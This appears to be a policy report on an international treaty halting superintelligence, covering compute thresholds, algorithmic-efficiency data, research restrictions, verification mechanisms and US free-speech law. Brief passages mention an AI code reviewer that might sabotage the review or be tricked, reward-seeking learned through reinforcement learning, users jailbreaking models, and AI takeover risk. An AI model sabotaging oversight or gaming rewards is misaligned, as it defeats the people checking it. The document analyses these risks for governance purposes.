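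Baker and colleagues' design for a trusted cluster is a better answer. The inspectors supply and operate the computers, while the developer controls the building around them. The developer feeds in its data, and the cluster might output only "pass" or "fail". Guards search people as they leave, and metal shielding blocks radio signals. The cluster could re-run parts of a training log without revealing the model. But both sides would have to trust the hardware, and Scher and Thiergart think this might take years of collaboration. Until then, a government that wants strong evidence has to accept more intrusive inspections.

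Military computers are harder to monitor because no government wants foreign inspectors in its intelligence agencies' data centres. The draft treaty therefore allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. This makes the treaty easier to sign, but a government planning a secret programme would probably choose such a site, so the automated checks would have to be most reliable there.

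Thierer and Thielman object to state control partly because of who could misuse the system. If inspectors can refuse to renew a licence, a government could use that power to shut down a political opponent's computers. Baker and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Another option is to let inspectors see which chips are running without giving them the power to stop any. Baker and colleagues also decline to recommend better lie detectors for staff interviews, because governments could abuse them.

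Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence itself is the greater threat to freedom. If a company built and controlled one, they argue, between one and ten people might hold unrivalled power. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants, control exports and conduct extensive surveillance. This is a good argument for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. Someone who shares Ball's doubts about the danger would see a definite increase in government power to guard against an unlikely event.

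People outside the United States and China have a further reason to object, because the arrangement would give the two countries that lead in AI a legal veto over everyone else's large-scale use of it. Other governments could suggest amendments, but the United States and China, as founding members, would decide whether to adopt them. Countries that refused to join could not buy AI chips or the machines to make them, and might face attack if they tried to build superintelligence. The designers argue that this arrangement reflects where power already lies and allows quick decisions.

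## Measurements of how far AI progress depends on compute

Counting chips limits what people can build only while dangerous AI needs a lot of them. How long that lasts depends on algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Several research groups have measured how quickly efficiency is improving and how much compute it takes to improve it.

### How fast the compute requirement is falling

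Models released years apart are hard to compare because most tests are too easy for the new ones or too hard for the old ones. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, choosing the values that best reproduced the scores. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability.

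They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F in this way:

C = k ln F + b.

Here k measures how much a developer gains by using more compute with the same methods, and b measures how good the methods are. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation share data and algorithms. The average value of k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their day, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

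This central estimate is very uncertain. Each Llama generation supplied only four models. The first two generations imply that the requirement falls fivefold and fourfold a year, and the third implies twentyfold. With statistical error included, the range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall a year. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the third generation's result but found no strong reason to leave it out. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, they found a ninefold fall a year, with a range from threefold to fortyfold. A 2024 study led by Ho had estimated a fall of about threefold a year.

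Some evidence suggests much slower change. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, a study of thousands of publicly released models, found that for most tasks, the best performance developers could reliably reach with a given amount of compute stayed stable over time. If the same were true of every dangerous ability, a compute threshold would last a long time. But mathematical reasoning, which AI research uses heavily, was a notable exception.

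### How long a threshold would last

Suppose a dangerous capability needs C₀ FLOP today, and inspectors can stop any training run above a limit L. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the limit stops working after t years, where

t = ln(C₀/L) / ln g.

If a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and the compute required falls sixfold each year, the requirement will reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in t = ln 100 / ln 6, or about 2.6 years. A developer could then build the system in mid-2029 without exceeding the limit.

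Restrictions might slow the improvement in efficiency, but nobody has measured by how much. The slower rates in the table are therefore illustrations, not forecasts. The last column uses the 16 H100s that the treaty allows outside monitored facilities. At 40% utilisation, these can perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Time until 16 H100s could do it in a year |
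|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 2.1 years (early 2029) | 2.8 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years (mid-2029) | 3.5 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years (early 2031) | 5.7 years |
| 2-fold | 6.6 years (mid-2033) | 9 years |
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 years (spring 2038) | 15.3 years |

The limit also lasts longer if restrictions start sooner. If they immediately cut the yearly fall in required compute from sixfold to twofold, the limit lasts 6.6 years. If they take effect after one more year of sixfold gains, the requirement will by then be 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the limit will fail about five years from now. Governments could keep lowering the limit instead, but at the sixfold rate they would have to reduce it from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in another 2.6 years, and even 16 H100s could cross that lower limit within weeks.

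Ho and colleagues' equation also shows how far a cap would set developers back. Cutting compute a hundredfold lowers capability by 0.168 × ln 100, or 0.77. Better methods and more compute have together advanced the frontier by about 0.55 a year, so the loss would equal about 17 months of progress. Recovering that capability through better methods alone would take 2.6 years. Halving compute would set developers back only two and a half months. ChinaTalk relies on the same relationship to argue that American companies could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than people might expect.

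### Anthropic's training runs

A starting point of 10²⁶ FLOP may already be too high to cover many leading models. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure comes from Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute and that many recent gains had come from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

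On LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) calls this really bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring compute, and notes that the totals include post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models, so its strongest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, he reasoned, a developer using this year's better methods would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, though both numbers are his guesses. Still, he is right that an enforcer mainly needs to know how much compute the most dangerous models require, which Anthropic's statement does not give.

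The disclosure has clearer implications for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A company that always stayed below their 10²⁶ threshold would have no duties under either law, however capable its models were. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had already left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported the Californian law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks it trains models more efficiently. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about 15 months of progress.

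### Capability that training compute does not measure

Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for good answers, can add a lot of capability for little compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives an example in an article written with staff from Google DeepMind. OpenAI's o1 was probably its earlier model GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning. That training probably used less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, so a regulator who added up the training compute would have seen only a small increase. Yet scores rose from 48% to 77% on a test of difficult science questions and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Some of the improvement came from letting o1 think for longer before answering.

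Kaplan found the same pattern in Anthropic's own models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of an index based on Ho and colleagues' method. A lower loss normally indicates a better model, but OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 and scored 137 against o3's 149.

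Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss. A limit based on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, which is more capable. Kaplan warned that such a limit might also push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to seek rewards in ways the developers did not intend.

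Pre-training still matters, however. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and reasoning. But METR estimates that this loss has fallen four to ten times as fast in 2026 as in 2022–2025, although Radar Digital notes that measures of capability have not sped up as much. The relationship between loss and capability has therefore changed within a year, so a law that fixed either loss or training compute as its measure might soon be out of date.

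Distillation trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one, called the teacher. This causes a different problem, because regulators typically count only the compute used to train the new model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. A law could add the teacher's compute to the total, but then every small model distilled from a large one would cross the threshold, including harmless ones. Regulators would also have to find out which teacher the developer used.

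Other abilities come from how people use a finished model. A user can let it reason for longer, have it attempt a problem many times, or connect it to the web and to programming tools, all without changing its training compute. A model that passed an inspection could therefore become more dangerous later if somebody gave it better tools or more time. Training spread over many sites would make inspection even harder.

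Epoch AI still sees a use for compute thresholds, because auditors can check how much compute a model used after training and compare the figure between companies. A threshold can pick out models that deserve a closer look, even if it predicts their abilities poorly. Such a rough filter suits a reporting regime better than a ban, because officials who missed a model could still learn of it from an incident or a whistleblower.

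### How much compute better methods require

A compute cap would stay effective for longer if it also stopped researchers from improving their methods. Barnett (2025) studied whether it would in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 innovations used to pre-train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and used the papers that introduced them to estimate the total FLOP in the experiments and the speed of the hardware.

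About half of the innovations needed less hardware than 8 H100s. The draft treaty would let anyone keep twice that much without monitoring. A cap on total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would also have allowed about half of the innovations. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is one of the innovations studied. Its inventors used one machine with eight older chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. All their published experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in roughly a day.

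Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. These were mostly more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, so nobody had to train a whole model to show that they worked. Some still needed a lot of hardware. One method of dividing a model among many chips required the equivalent of about 50 H100s to test, so a cap on hardware would have blocked it even though a cap on operations would not have.

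Barnett's method has errors in both directions. He counted only published experiments, so he missed the failures and much of the later testing of ideas on larger models. But the researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to save it, so they may have used more than they needed. He also left out post-training and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the number of operations grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the amount of hardware grew by a factor of 2.1 a year (1.4 to 2.8). If this continued until 2028, the median innovation would need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, and a strict cap would block far more research than it would have in the past. But the trend may partly reflect what researchers could afford rather than what their ideas required.

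Barnett, who works at the same institute as the treaty's drafters, concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically and that governments would have to combine them with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

### Methods that pay off at large scale

An innovation that takes little compute to discover may still need a lot of compute to be useful. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing newer features from a small Transformer one at a time and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. For most features, the compute needed less than doubled. The savings also overlapped. Together, all the changes since the LSTM, an older design, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7.

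The researchers then trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the scale of a typical notable model in 2023, and found that efficiency at that scale had improved 3,360-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain came from two changes whose benefits depended on scale: the move from LSTMs to Transformers, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data. For a developer with very little compute, the gain over the same period was less than 100-fold. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, might substantially slow algorithmic progress, because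 researchers could neither use nor easily recognise methods that work best at large scale.

That is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million weights, and a small error in the slope makes a big difference over that range. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and everything discovered after 2023. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test whether efficiency improves faster at larger scales and assumed that it does not.

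Even if the extrapolation is right, it helps the draft treaty only to a limited extent. The treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is about 77 times the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues found a 3,360-fold gain, so a developer working just below the limit could get nearly all of the gains they describe. Developers with only a handful of chips would be the ones at a disadvantage. A cap could also keep developers from discovering the value of future innovations that pay off only above 10²⁴ FLOP. That protection is uncertain, because the Transformer's inventors found it with very little hardware, even though its advantage turned out to increase with scale.

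### Compute for experiments and for running AI

Researchers who think compute remains a bottleneck note that training the final model is only one of its uses. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that more compute lets researchers run more experiments to test their ideas. If most ideas fail, a laboratory that can test 100 a month will find good ones faster than one that can test five, even if each test is small.

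Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose using this bottleneck to slow AI down. In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on research into more capable AI. They would cap that share at 15%, with the rest going to customers and safety work, and have auditors verify how companies divide their compute. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. That is a substantial delay for a measure that leaves the companies' chips in use, but Larsen and Dean think it is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover.

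Running AI also takes a lot of hardware. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. Another estimate in the article puts inference at 44% of OpenAI's compute. OpenAI could not easily set aside half of its chips for a single months-long training run, because it needed them for customers and experiments.

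A violator with few chips would also be limited in how many copies of a model it could run. If 500,000 chips could run a million copies of some model, 16 of the same chips could run 32. Reasoning models tighten this limit because they need more compute per use. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to such models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but with much more compute needed each time someone uses the model. Control over chips could therefore limit what people do with a forbidden model even after they had trained it.

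This protects against dangers that require many copies working at once, such as automating a large research programme. It does much less against a model that could help one person design a pathogen. A model that was good at hacking might also take control of other people's computers, so its owner's chips would no longer limit how many copies could run.

### Applying the trends to a ban

All of these figures come from a period when companies competed freely and bought as many chips as they could. The compute budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent progress in algorithms may have come from this growth, as developers reached the scales at which Transformers work best. If so, efficiency would improve more slowly once a ban stopped budgets from growing, and the sixfold rate would be too pessimistic. A ban would also discourage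 investment and leave fewer people working on better methods.

Barnett expects, however, that researchers who carried on with little compute would run smaller experiments, abandon bad ideas earlier and look for methods suited to small systems. Companies in the past had less reason to do this, so their record may understate what a determined group could achieve with few chips.

China's progress with fewer chips is weak evidence of what a secret programme could achieve with few chips, because Chinese companies could copy American methods. If a worldwide ban had stopped all open frontier development, a secret programme would have to find its own improvements, probably more slowly than Chinese companies have.

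AI's work on algorithms may now matter more than any of these human responses. METR found that growth in compute did not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic. McCandlish expects progress to quicken further as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs do not get much larger. Existing models can do this work without anyone training a new one. If a ban allowed this, efficiency could improve faster than it did in the years Ho and colleagues measured.

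## Restricting published research and finding secret programmes

Limits on chips fail sooner if researchers keep finding ways to do more with less hardware, so the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also restricts research. They admit that this is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they see three ways unrestricted research would defeat the treaty. First, the compute required keeps falling steadily. Second, a single discovery could bring dangerous training within reach of ordinary computers with little warning. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at the threefold yearly rate they assume. Third, researchers might succeed with a different approach to AI, perhaps one modelled on the brain, that needs far fewer chips. People learn from much less data than today's models do, which suggests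 that much more efficient methods exist.

A ban would forbid restricted research, which advances AI capabilities or weakens verification. In the draft treaty, this includes better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, and better AI chips or ways of making them. Nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish this research. Some related research, which the drafters call controlled, would remain legal but monitored. Scientists could freely use AI for specific purposes, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, as long as they did not advance its general abilities.

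That last condition is hard to apply. A faster way to train a weather model might work equally well for a chatbot, and the inventor might not know until somebody tried it. The treaty lets a division of its technical body change which research is restricted as the science changes. This helps the treaty deal with unexpected discoveries, but a researcher could not be sure that a project begun legally would still be legal a year later.

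### The people inspectors would have to watch

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, leaves open where the boundary should lie and asks how governments could check that researchers respect it. He has three kinds of violator in mind:

- a government running a secret project, with good security and perhaps hidden data centres
- an established AI company, which is highly capable and generally obeys the law
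- a rogue academic or small group, probably with few chips and an ideological motive.

Few people can currently advance the frontier of AI. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named by the developers of six leading models and got 2,708. Some companies publish no such list, so the researchers estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff in total. An agency could realistically keep in touch with 5,000 people, but not with the millions who have basic technical knowledge of AI.

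The small number of experts matters less as AI takes over their work. Scher points out that most AI research has required both experts and compute, but once AI can do the research, a violator needs only compute. In August 2025, he and his colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to make much difference. Anthropic's progress has since roughly doubled in speed, largely because AI helps with the research, so their assessment is out of date.

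### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher lists 28 mechanisms and groups them by what they target.

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Mostly established methods; lie detection is unreliable |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, review before publication, signed statements | Signed statements are easy; automated review needs protection against cheating |
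| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, monitoring what people ask models to do | Much research still to do |
| Spread of models and knowledge | 3 | Keeping algorithms secret, preventing the development or spread of models that can automate research | Company security is unlikely to stop a determined government |

Five of the 28 mechanisms are not verification in the usual sense. For example, Scher includes public declarations by world leaders that secret AI research is a serious offence, even for someone acting on orders. He ranked the mechanisms by informally weighing their benefits and drawbacks, and nobody has tested them under a real ban on AI research. The list therefore shows what governments could try but gives little evidence of how often they would succeed.

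The mechanisms also vary in how much power they give authorities. Under the more intrusive ones, researchers would work in secure rooms without their phones, on computers that record what they do. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He considers whistleblower schemes much safer in this respect.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

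People inside a secret project know things that satellites and power meters might miss. Scher puts whistleblowers at the top of his list for finding such projects. He suggests as a model the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives informants 10–30% of the money it collects in sanctions and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Informants can report anonymously, and the law protects them from retaliation.

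The draft treaty emphasises protecting informants rather than paying them. Informants and their families could get asylum, confidentiality agreements would not bind them, and any government that mistreated them would be breaking the treaty. The drafters mention payments as an option, but warn that governments may regard them as bribes to betray one's country. The American formula would need changing in any case, because a share of the sanctions, though valuable when a rich company pays a fine, is worth nothing when a government refuses to pay. A fund that offered fixed rewards would avoid this problem.

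The chance of a leak depends heavily on the number of staff. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 staff, the chance that at least one person reports it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. With ten staff, it is just under 10%. The real chances would be lower in a well-run state project, because the government could choose loyal people, isolate them and threaten their relatives. Automation also helps the violator, because replacing 190 researchers with AI removes that many potential informants.

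Intelligence agencies could look for other traces, such as payments for chips or unusual hiring. Inspectors could interview leading researchers, with an official from each researcher's own country present to prevent abuse. Undercover officers could pose as recruiters for a secret project or as buyers of unregistered chips, which would make genuine offers riskier to accept. Scher also includes polygraphs. Scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening, but he thinks even a weak signal could justify a closer look.

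Once investigators have a suspect, they need access. Scher suggests search warrants from an international judge whom the host country has accepted, and inspections at short notice that no country may refuse. The draft treaty gives inspectors less access, since it requires consensus in the Executive Council and normally allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country.

### Auditors, code review and review before publication

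Inspectors can use much more direct methods at organisations that have declared themselves. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes the same for high-risk AI organisations. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would supply these resident auditors, who could question staff, follow daily work and compare what they saw with the company's records. A nuclear inspector can see whether a pump is running, but an AI auditor has to understand code. The auditors' main handicap is volume, because a large company produces far more code than a few people can read.

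Scher would therefore have an AI system screen all the code, experiment logs and research documents at these organisations. The system would report only possible violations to inspectors, so the company's other secrets would stay private. Suppose a company's staff make 10,000 changes to its code in a week, and ten of them are part of restricted research. If the system catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other changes, inspectors receive nine real cases and about 100 false alarms. A small team could probably investigate that many.

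But a company that wanted to cheat would keep the incriminating code away from the system. Inspectors would need proof that the company had submitted everything, which Scher considers one of the two main difficulties. The other is the reliability of the reviewing AI. It must be able to recognise a new method, resist attempts to trick it and refrain from sabotaging the review.

Signed statements are far cheaper. A company could have at least five employees from different divisions periodically certify that it was doing no restricted research, much as American executives must certify their company's accounts. Scher thinks this would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. It would still make the signatories personally answerable and give each of them a reason to ask questions.

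Review before publication is meant to stop forbidden knowledge from spreading. Researchers in high-risk fields would send their results to the authorities, who might use software to clear harmless papers quickly. Many computer scientists develop code in public, where anyone can see each change immediately, and they would have to keep such projects private until a reviewer approved them.

However, reviewers see a paper only after its authors have made the discovery, so Scher also suggests that researchers register their plans before they start. Because nobody can reliably predict what an experiment will reveal, registration would mainly prevent accidental violations and make it hard for a company that ran an unregistered experiment to claim it had misunderstood the rules.

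The draft treaty creates a further problem for any such review because its technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. If researchers submitted a dangerous discovery, officials would keep it from the public but deliver it to the two governments best able to run a secret programme. A safer design would let reviewers reject a paper without sending its contents to either government.

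### Data centres that nobody has declared

Scher concludes that secret data centres are the most difficult challenge. A violator could use one to test ideas, or to run AI models that generate the ideas and write the code. Code review and resident auditors would not help, because the authorities would not know where the data centre was.

Small sites are the hardest to find. Eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations Barnett studied, and Scher describes clusters of that size as effectively undetectable.

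A violator with a few chips would still need to test promising ideas at scale, because engineers at AI companies report that many ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones. Scher would have inspectors check all training on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. If a group made a discovery on eight hidden chips and then rented 1,000 registered ones to test it, inspectors could notice the new method and catch the group.

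Scher considers this check especially valuable, and it would work well against academics and small companies. A government could avoid it by building a large secret cluster and doing both research and training there, but intelligence agencies would then have more to find, including the chips, the electricity supply and the staff. The research restrictions therefore depend on hardware controls to keep hidden clusters small, and those controls in turn depend on the restrictions to keep small clusters harmless.

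### Who would stop and who would continue

Some critics say that a ban would stop the wrong people. Companies and universities have known addresses and publish much of their work, so they would obey first, while secret programmes carried on. If everyone else has stopped completely, a secret programme that makes any progress will eventually take the lead. It also starts with everything others published before the ban, and perhaps with stolen model weights.

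The critics are right about the order, but the danger also depends on how fast a secret programme works. Suppose one starts six months behind the leading companies and works at a tenth of their former speed. It would take five years to reach the point where they stopped. If superintelligence was another two years away at the companies' former speed, the programme would take 25 years in total to build it, whereas the companies would have taken two years without a ban. At half the companies' former speed, the programme would take five years.

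A secret programme would probably be slow, because most researchers want a legal career and few investors would put money into a crime. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced.

Research would probably not slow down in the same proportion, because the first researchers to leave may be the less productive ones and a smaller field duplicates less work. At the sixfold rate, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP lasts 2.6 years. If progress fell in proportion to effort, a 90% cut in effort would extend that to about 26 years. If progress fell only with the square root of effort, the limit would last about eight years. Neither calculation counts AI as part of the workforce. A violator with enough chips could replace many of the missing people with AI,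 which criminal law would not deter.

Secrecy also deprives researchers of criticism from their peers. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, recall that physicists led by Leo Szilard began to withhold results before the United States had an official atomic secrecy programme. One unpublished measurement showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. They might have noticed their mistake if the American result had been published. This is a single case, but it shows how withholding a result can delay a rival who has already thought of the right experiment.

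These handicaps affect small groups most and governments least. A government can pay its researchers well, order them to work and protect them from prosecution. It can build a larger cluster than a private criminal could, although a hidden site would still be much smaller than the data centres of today's leading companies. It would find criticism harder to replace, because every expert it invites to check the work is another person who might reveal it.

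The critics also point out that a secret programme that did succeed would have had no outside auditors and probably little safety research, which the delay does not remedy. Someone who thinks outside scrutiny greatly improves the odds of a good outcome would want a long delay in exchange for losing it. The loss would not matter to those who, like Yudkowsky and Soares, expect any superintelligence built with current methods to be fatal.

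### Open models, universities and safety research

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, would be among the easiest to stop. A violation would be visible on the internet, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already searches scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work. Nobody could recall models already downloaded, but authorities could restrict the chips that run them. One of Scher's mechanisms would let monitored chips run only approved models. A hospital that had adapted an open model to summarise X-ray reports might then need approval for its own version. Similar locks on digital films and music have a poor record, so determined violators might get round the restriction while the hospital obeyed it.

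University researchers usually have few chips, but the ban would have to include them because good ideas often come from small experiments. Scher expects that if rogue academics make any progress, it will be slow or come from an entirely new approach to AI. The ban would also restrict law-abiding academics considerably. A student could still apply AI to medicine, but could not publish a more efficient way to train general-purpose models, and a professor could not supervise that work. Scher and colleagues hope to do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that the restrictions within the field may have to be fairly broad.

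Safety research is particularly hard to regulate because the treaty depends on its success, but its methods can also make AI more capable or more useful. One possible condition for lifting the restrictions is a strong field of alignment research that has been solving problems for years. Yet a strict reviewer might have forbidden training from human feedback, which researchers concerned about safety helped to develop and which became a standard way of making chatbots helpful.

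Safety researchers would also have to work with old models. Scher and colleagues themselves expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in more advanced AI, which the ban would prevent anyone from building. But existing models still have plenty of unsolved problems, such as users tricking them into giving answers that their developers tried to prevent. Researchers would have useful safety work for several years, though it is much less clear that this work alone could produce the evidence needed to end the ban.

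### American law on controlling publication

In the United States, a ban on publishing AI research would run into the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that block publication in advance. Mark and Scher (Scher also helped draft the treaty) think that classifying AI research as secret would lead to such orders.

The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Most government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but information about the design of nuclear weapons is "born secret". The law restricts it from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person works in private and has never seen a government document. A similar rule for AI could cover a dangerous training method before any official had heard of it.

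A court has directly considered the rule only once. In 1979 The Progressive, a political magazine, planned to publish an article that supposedly explained how a hydrogen bomb works. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop it. The judge agreed, reasoning that freedom of speech does not extend to information that could destroy life itself. Then a newspaper published a letter containing much the same information, and the government dropped the case. The Supreme Court never decided whether the rule is constitutional.

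*Progressive* gives supporters of a ban only limited help. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the order failed to keep the information secret. The government also had an easier case than it would have with AI. To justify a prior restraint, it must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, a test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. Everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated comparable destruction. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face proved that models can cause real harm, but a judge would probably still want evidence that a particular paper would lead to catastrophe.

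Whether computer code counts as speech is a separate question. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an arms export licence. A district court ruled in 1996 that his source code was speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel found the licensing rules unconstitutional by two votes to one. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision, so *Bernstein* is influential but not binding.

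The judges in *Bernstein* based their reasoning on the fact that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment likely protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights. Because nobody can read ideas in billions of numbers, the weights are more like object code, the version of a program that only a machine uses. The judges did not extend protection to object code.

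If they are right, the government could restrict open-weight models more easily than the papers describing how to train them. It could require a licence to release a model, provided that officials applied clear standards, decided promptly and had to justify each refusal. Developers would also need to be able to appeal to a court. Courts have also upheld restrictions on software based on what it does, such as helping people make untraceable guns.

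This is a problem for a ban that relies on research restrictions, because the law would give the most protection to the form of knowledge that spreads most easily. A published method can make everyone's chips more effective, while an open model needs chips to run and may be out of date within a year. A treaty would not solve this problem, because the Supreme Court has held that treaties cannot override constitutional rights.

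Congress could avoid much of the problem by regulating what researchers do instead of what they write. For example, it could forbid certain experiments on large clusters or withdraw federal funding from restricted research. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could start by restricting funding and publication. Restricting funding would be the safer of the two in the United States, but it would have little effect on companies that pay for their own research.

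### Plan A: opening research to everyone

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, takes almost the opposite approach. It recommends, but does not forecast, Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does happen.

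Plan A depends on total research transparency. Nearly everything an AI researcher can see, such as training code and model designs, would be public, and outsiders could run the same experiments as the companies' own staff. Weights and customer data would remain secret, and even the researchers could not read the weights directly. Each country would regulate its own companies. If one government disliked something in the other's research, the two would discuss it and might agree on a ban.

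*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) explains why such transparency would make rules easier to write and enforce. Cotra, who works at METR, had just spent months gathering information from four AI companies about the risk of losing control of their models. METR had to justify each question in advance by connecting it to that risk, so it could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Company lawyers and press officers checked the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss them. Once a wider group of experts could join in, they raised many points the small group had missed.

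If research were open, outsiders could notice dangers that nobody had thought to ask about. Once people agreed that a practice was dangerous, they could check whether a company was doing it. Researchers at rival companies would be particularly good at this, because they understand the work and would be glad to catch a competitor. A law could even be a little vague, since experts could object in public when a company violated the spirit of the law.

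The drawback of publishing research is that secret programmes could read it too. Plan A's rough guess is that two thirds of new algorithmic progress would leak to such programmes under total transparency, compared with about 14% if researchers worked in sealed facilities. Plan A accepts the leaks because it treats bad regulation as a bigger concern than secret projects. It also proposes slowing the search for better algorithms and letting AI improve mainly through more compute, which a secret programme cannot get from published research.

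Rodriguez and Cox base their confidence on the size of the declared data centres. They report that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that owners could declare, and that a project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open projects. Under Plan A, the open projects continue to advance, so a slower secret programme falls further behind. Under a ban, the open projects stop advancing, so the same programme gradually catches up.

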